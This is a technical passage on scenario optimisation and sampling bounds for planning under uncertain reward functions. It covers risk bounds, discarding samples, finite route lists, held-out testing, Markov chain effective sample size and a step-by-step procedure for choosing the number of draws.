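A theorem from control engineering, part of a method called the scenario approach, accounts for the optimisation if the problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Each sample is a scenario that the solution has to satisfy. The linear program that maximises the sampled minimum has this form, and its value t is the plan's lowest return under the sampled reward functions. The risk is the probability that a reward function drawn from the posterior gives the plan a return below t.

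If the problem has d decision variables, the average risk is at most

d / (N + 1).

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published a bound of this kind in 2005, and Campi and Simone Garatti worked out the full distribution in 2008. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) rederives the average from conformal prediction, a method that puts error margins on predictions by ranking past errors.

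The argument is similar to the one that gave 1/(N + 1) for a single plan. We draw one more reward function and solve the problem with all N + 1. In a convex problem with d variables, there are at most d samples whose individual removal would let the planner achieve a higher worst-case value. The new reward function can give the old plan a value below its previous worst case only if it is one of these samples. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the probability of this is at most d/(N + 1).

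The linear program may have thousands of variables, one for each state and action, but d can be much smaller. The returns depend on the plan only through its feature counts, and the feature counts that randomised policies can achieve form a convex set, so we can treat the feature counts and t as the decision variables. With ten features, d is 11, and with 1,000 draws the average risk is at most 11/1,001, or 1.1%. For a plan fixed in advance, the risk of falling below its sampled minimum averages 0.1%, so optimising can make the average risk up to eleven times as high.

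Campi and Garatti's theorem also gives a confidence level. The chance that the risk exceeds q is at most

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^(N−i).

This is the tolerance formula with d in place of k. An optimised plan with d variables therefore needs as many draws as a fixed plan scored on its d-th smallest return. For d = 11, q = 5% and 95% confidence, this takes about 340 draws instead of 59. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use a simpler rule that is always sufficient,

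N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/δ) + d),

where δ is one minus the confidence. It gives 560 draws for the same case. They apply the theorem to a controller for a simulated Boeing 747, with scenarios drawn from the controller's own past prediction errors.

### Discarding the worst samples

A planner that follows the theorem may draw far more samples than it needs and end up too cautious. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, give an example where a solution must stay inside a sphere of random radius. Only the smallest sampled radius matters, however many variables there are. The radius is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so its 5th percentile is 1.35. For a risk of 5%, they draw 923 samples with 30 variables and 2,230 with 100. The smallest sampled radius then averages −0.21 and −0.46 respectively, so the problem usually has no solution.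 At their stated confidence of 99.9%, the theorem's formula requires even more samples, about 990 and 2,660, which would lower the smallest radius further.

The remedy is to discard some of the worst samples, as the tolerance limit does when it uses a higher rank. One procedure solves the problem, removes the d samples that hold the solution in place, and solves it again, until it has removed r samples in total. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the average risk is then at most

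(r + d) / (N + 1).

With 1,000 draws and d = 11, removing 33 reward functions over three rounds raises the limit on the average risk from 1.1% to 4.4%, but lets the planner promise a higher return. This result holds when exactly d samples support the solution at each stage. O'Sullivan and colleagues say they are working on extending their link with conformal prediction to other cases.

The designer has to fix r, the number of samples to discard, before seeing the samples, because discarding until the guarantee looks good is optimising again. The bound also depends on how the discarded samples are chosen. For a general removal rule, it has an additional factor of C(r + d − 1, r). With r = 33 and d = 11, this factor is about 1.9 billion, which makes the bound on the average useless. A bound that holds with a stated confidence can still work, because its binomial sum shrinks exponentially with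 N, but it needs more samples.

Picallo and Dörfler reduce this loss by counting how many samples determine the solution. In their example only one does, and their method discards 5 samples when there are 30 variables and 17 when there are 100. The average radius rises to 0.49 and 0.58, respectively, still well below 1.35. If a designer knows in advance that only the radius matters, she can use the tolerance formula directly. At 99.9% confidence, it allows her to use the 27th smallest of 923 radii, which averages about 1.1.

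### Choosing from a list of routes

The theorem does not directly cover a robot that has to pick one route from a list. A mix of two routes is not a route, so the problem isn't convex. The limit of d supporting samples also fails. Each rejected route may have been ruled out by a different reward hypothesis, and removing any of those hypotheses could change the choice. The number of samples that affect the choice can then be as large as the number of routes.

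Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, describes several ways to handle nonconvex problems. One divides the problem into convex pieces. His own method requires the solution to satisfy every sampled constraint by a margin. Its guarantee covers all candidate solutions at once, whether or not the problem is convex, but requires many samples. One term in the risk bound, √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), adds 3.9 percentage points by itself at N = 1,000 and 95% confidence.

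A finite list has a simpler solution. If the chance of overrating any one of M routes is at most δ/M, the chance of overrating at least one of them is at most δ. For the sampled minimum with q = 5% and δ = 5%, this requires

M × 0.95^N ≤ 0.05.

Ten routes need 104 draws, a thousand need 194, and a million need 328. The planner can also use a higher rank than the smallest return. With 1,000 draws, the 25th smallest return is a valid bound for all 1,000 routes together, compared with the 39th for a single route fixed in advance. The designer has to fix the list of routes before drawing the samples.

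Alternatively, the robot can choose its route at random, with probabilities that the planner optimises. This makes the problem convex, so the theorem applies, but t is then a guarantee about the average return over the robot's random choices, and a particular trip may return less.

### Separate draws for planning and testing

A planner can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the plan with one set of sampled reward functions and testing it on another. Because the plan is fixed before the test samples are drawn, the simple tolerance formula applies no matter how the planner found the plan.

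Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use this design for uncertain dynamics. They learn a policy on one set of sampled environments and certify it on another. In five of their six tests, each set contained 300 environments. The table gives the certified risk, at 99% confidence, and the range of true risks across those five tests. The last column gives the average that the counting argument predicts.

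| Worst results ignored | Certified risk | True risk | (Results ignored + 1)/301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1.6–3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 2.6–5.7% | 3.7% |

The certified figures are cautious partly because Schnitzer and colleagues have to estimate each environment from recorded behaviour. They say their results also apply to uncertain rewards. If a planner can compute the exact return under each reward hypothesis and promises the lowest return from 300 test draws, the certified risk is 1.5%.

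Holding back half the draws leaves fewer for choosing the plan. This matters little when draws are quick to compute. If each draw requires solving a planning problem, the designer can keep the test set small, since 59 draws are enough for a rough check at q = 5%.

### Draws from a Markov chain

All these counts assume independent draws, and Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't produce them. Each step of Brown and Niekum's chain changes the weights in increments of 0.01, so successive reward functions are similar. They ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 because those still depend on the starting point (burn-in), and kept every 20th step after that (thinning), which left 495 draws. Their companion paper explains that they thin the chain because the bound relies on independent samples.

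The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. The usual formula is

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ_t ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the correlation between the returns of two draws t steps apart. If the correlation starts at 0.9 for neighbouring draws and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with every further step, the sum is 9. A thousand draws are then worth about 53.

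For a percentile, the planner should apply this formula to a series that is 1 when the return falls below x_q and 0 otherwise. A chain can move quickly through ordinary reward functions but visit the bad tail rarely and stay there for a long time. The average return may then look well estimated even though the sample contains only one or two separate visits to the tail.

Correlated samples tend to give a milder minimum than the same number of independent samples. Suppose a chain stays at each reward function for ten steps before jumping to an independent one. A thousand steps then contain only 100 different reward functions, and the shortcut's expected minimum is −0.51 instead of −1.24. Sixty steps contain only six, so the chance that their minimum is at or below the 5th percentile is 26%, instead of the 95% that the 59-sample rule gives for independent samples.

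Burn-in can cause an error in the other direction. If the chain starts at an extreme hypothesis and the planner keeps that first draw, lengthening the chain reduces the draw's effect on the average but not on the minimum.

For a maximin planner, even the choice of how much to thin the chain affects how cautious the plan is. If Brown and Niekum had kept every fifth step instead of every 20th, the same chain would have given 1,980 draws instead of 495. If the draws were independent and the returns normally distributed, the expected minimum would move from about 3.0 to 3.4 standard deviations below the mean.

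No formula based on a single chain can detect a region that the chain has never visited. If the posterior has one cluster of hypotheses in which lava is harmless and another in which it is deadly, a chain may never leave the first cluster and still appear to mix well. Running several chains from widely spaced starting points makes finding the second cluster more likely.

### A procedure for choosing N

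A designer can put these results together as follows:

1. **Fix q.** She decides how much of the bad tail matters before looking at any plans, and does not change q to suit the computing budget.
2. **Choose N so that qN is large.** With q = 5% and 1,000 independent draws, about 50 fall in the tail, and the standard error of the tail share is 0.7 percentage points. For a Markov chain, she counts effective draws.
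3. **Double N and compare the plans.** The planner solves the problem again with a new sample twice as large. If it chooses a different plan, she scores both plans on the larger sample. A clear difference means that the first sample was too small, while nearly equal scores mean that the choice hardly matters by her criterion.
4. **Test the chosen plan on fresh draws.** The planner takes no part in choosing these draws and doesn't use them to adjust the plan.

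The comparison in step 3 works for a percentile, and for CVaR if the tail average is finite, because the target stays the same when N doubles. With the sampled minimum, a change of plan may simply mean that the planner has become more cautious.

In step 4, suppose the planner has chosen the shortcut and tests it on 1,000 fresh reward functions. If the shortcut does worse than the road under 23 of them, the designer can be 95% confident that the posterior probability of the shortcut doing worse is below 3.3%, which is within her limit of 5%. If the shortcut fails the test, she needs a new test sample for the next plan, because reusing the old one would make it part of the search.

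This kind of test can check a percentile for any return distribution. It can check CVaR only if the returns have a known lower limit, because otherwise a catastrophe too rare to appear in the test sample could lower the tail average by any amount.
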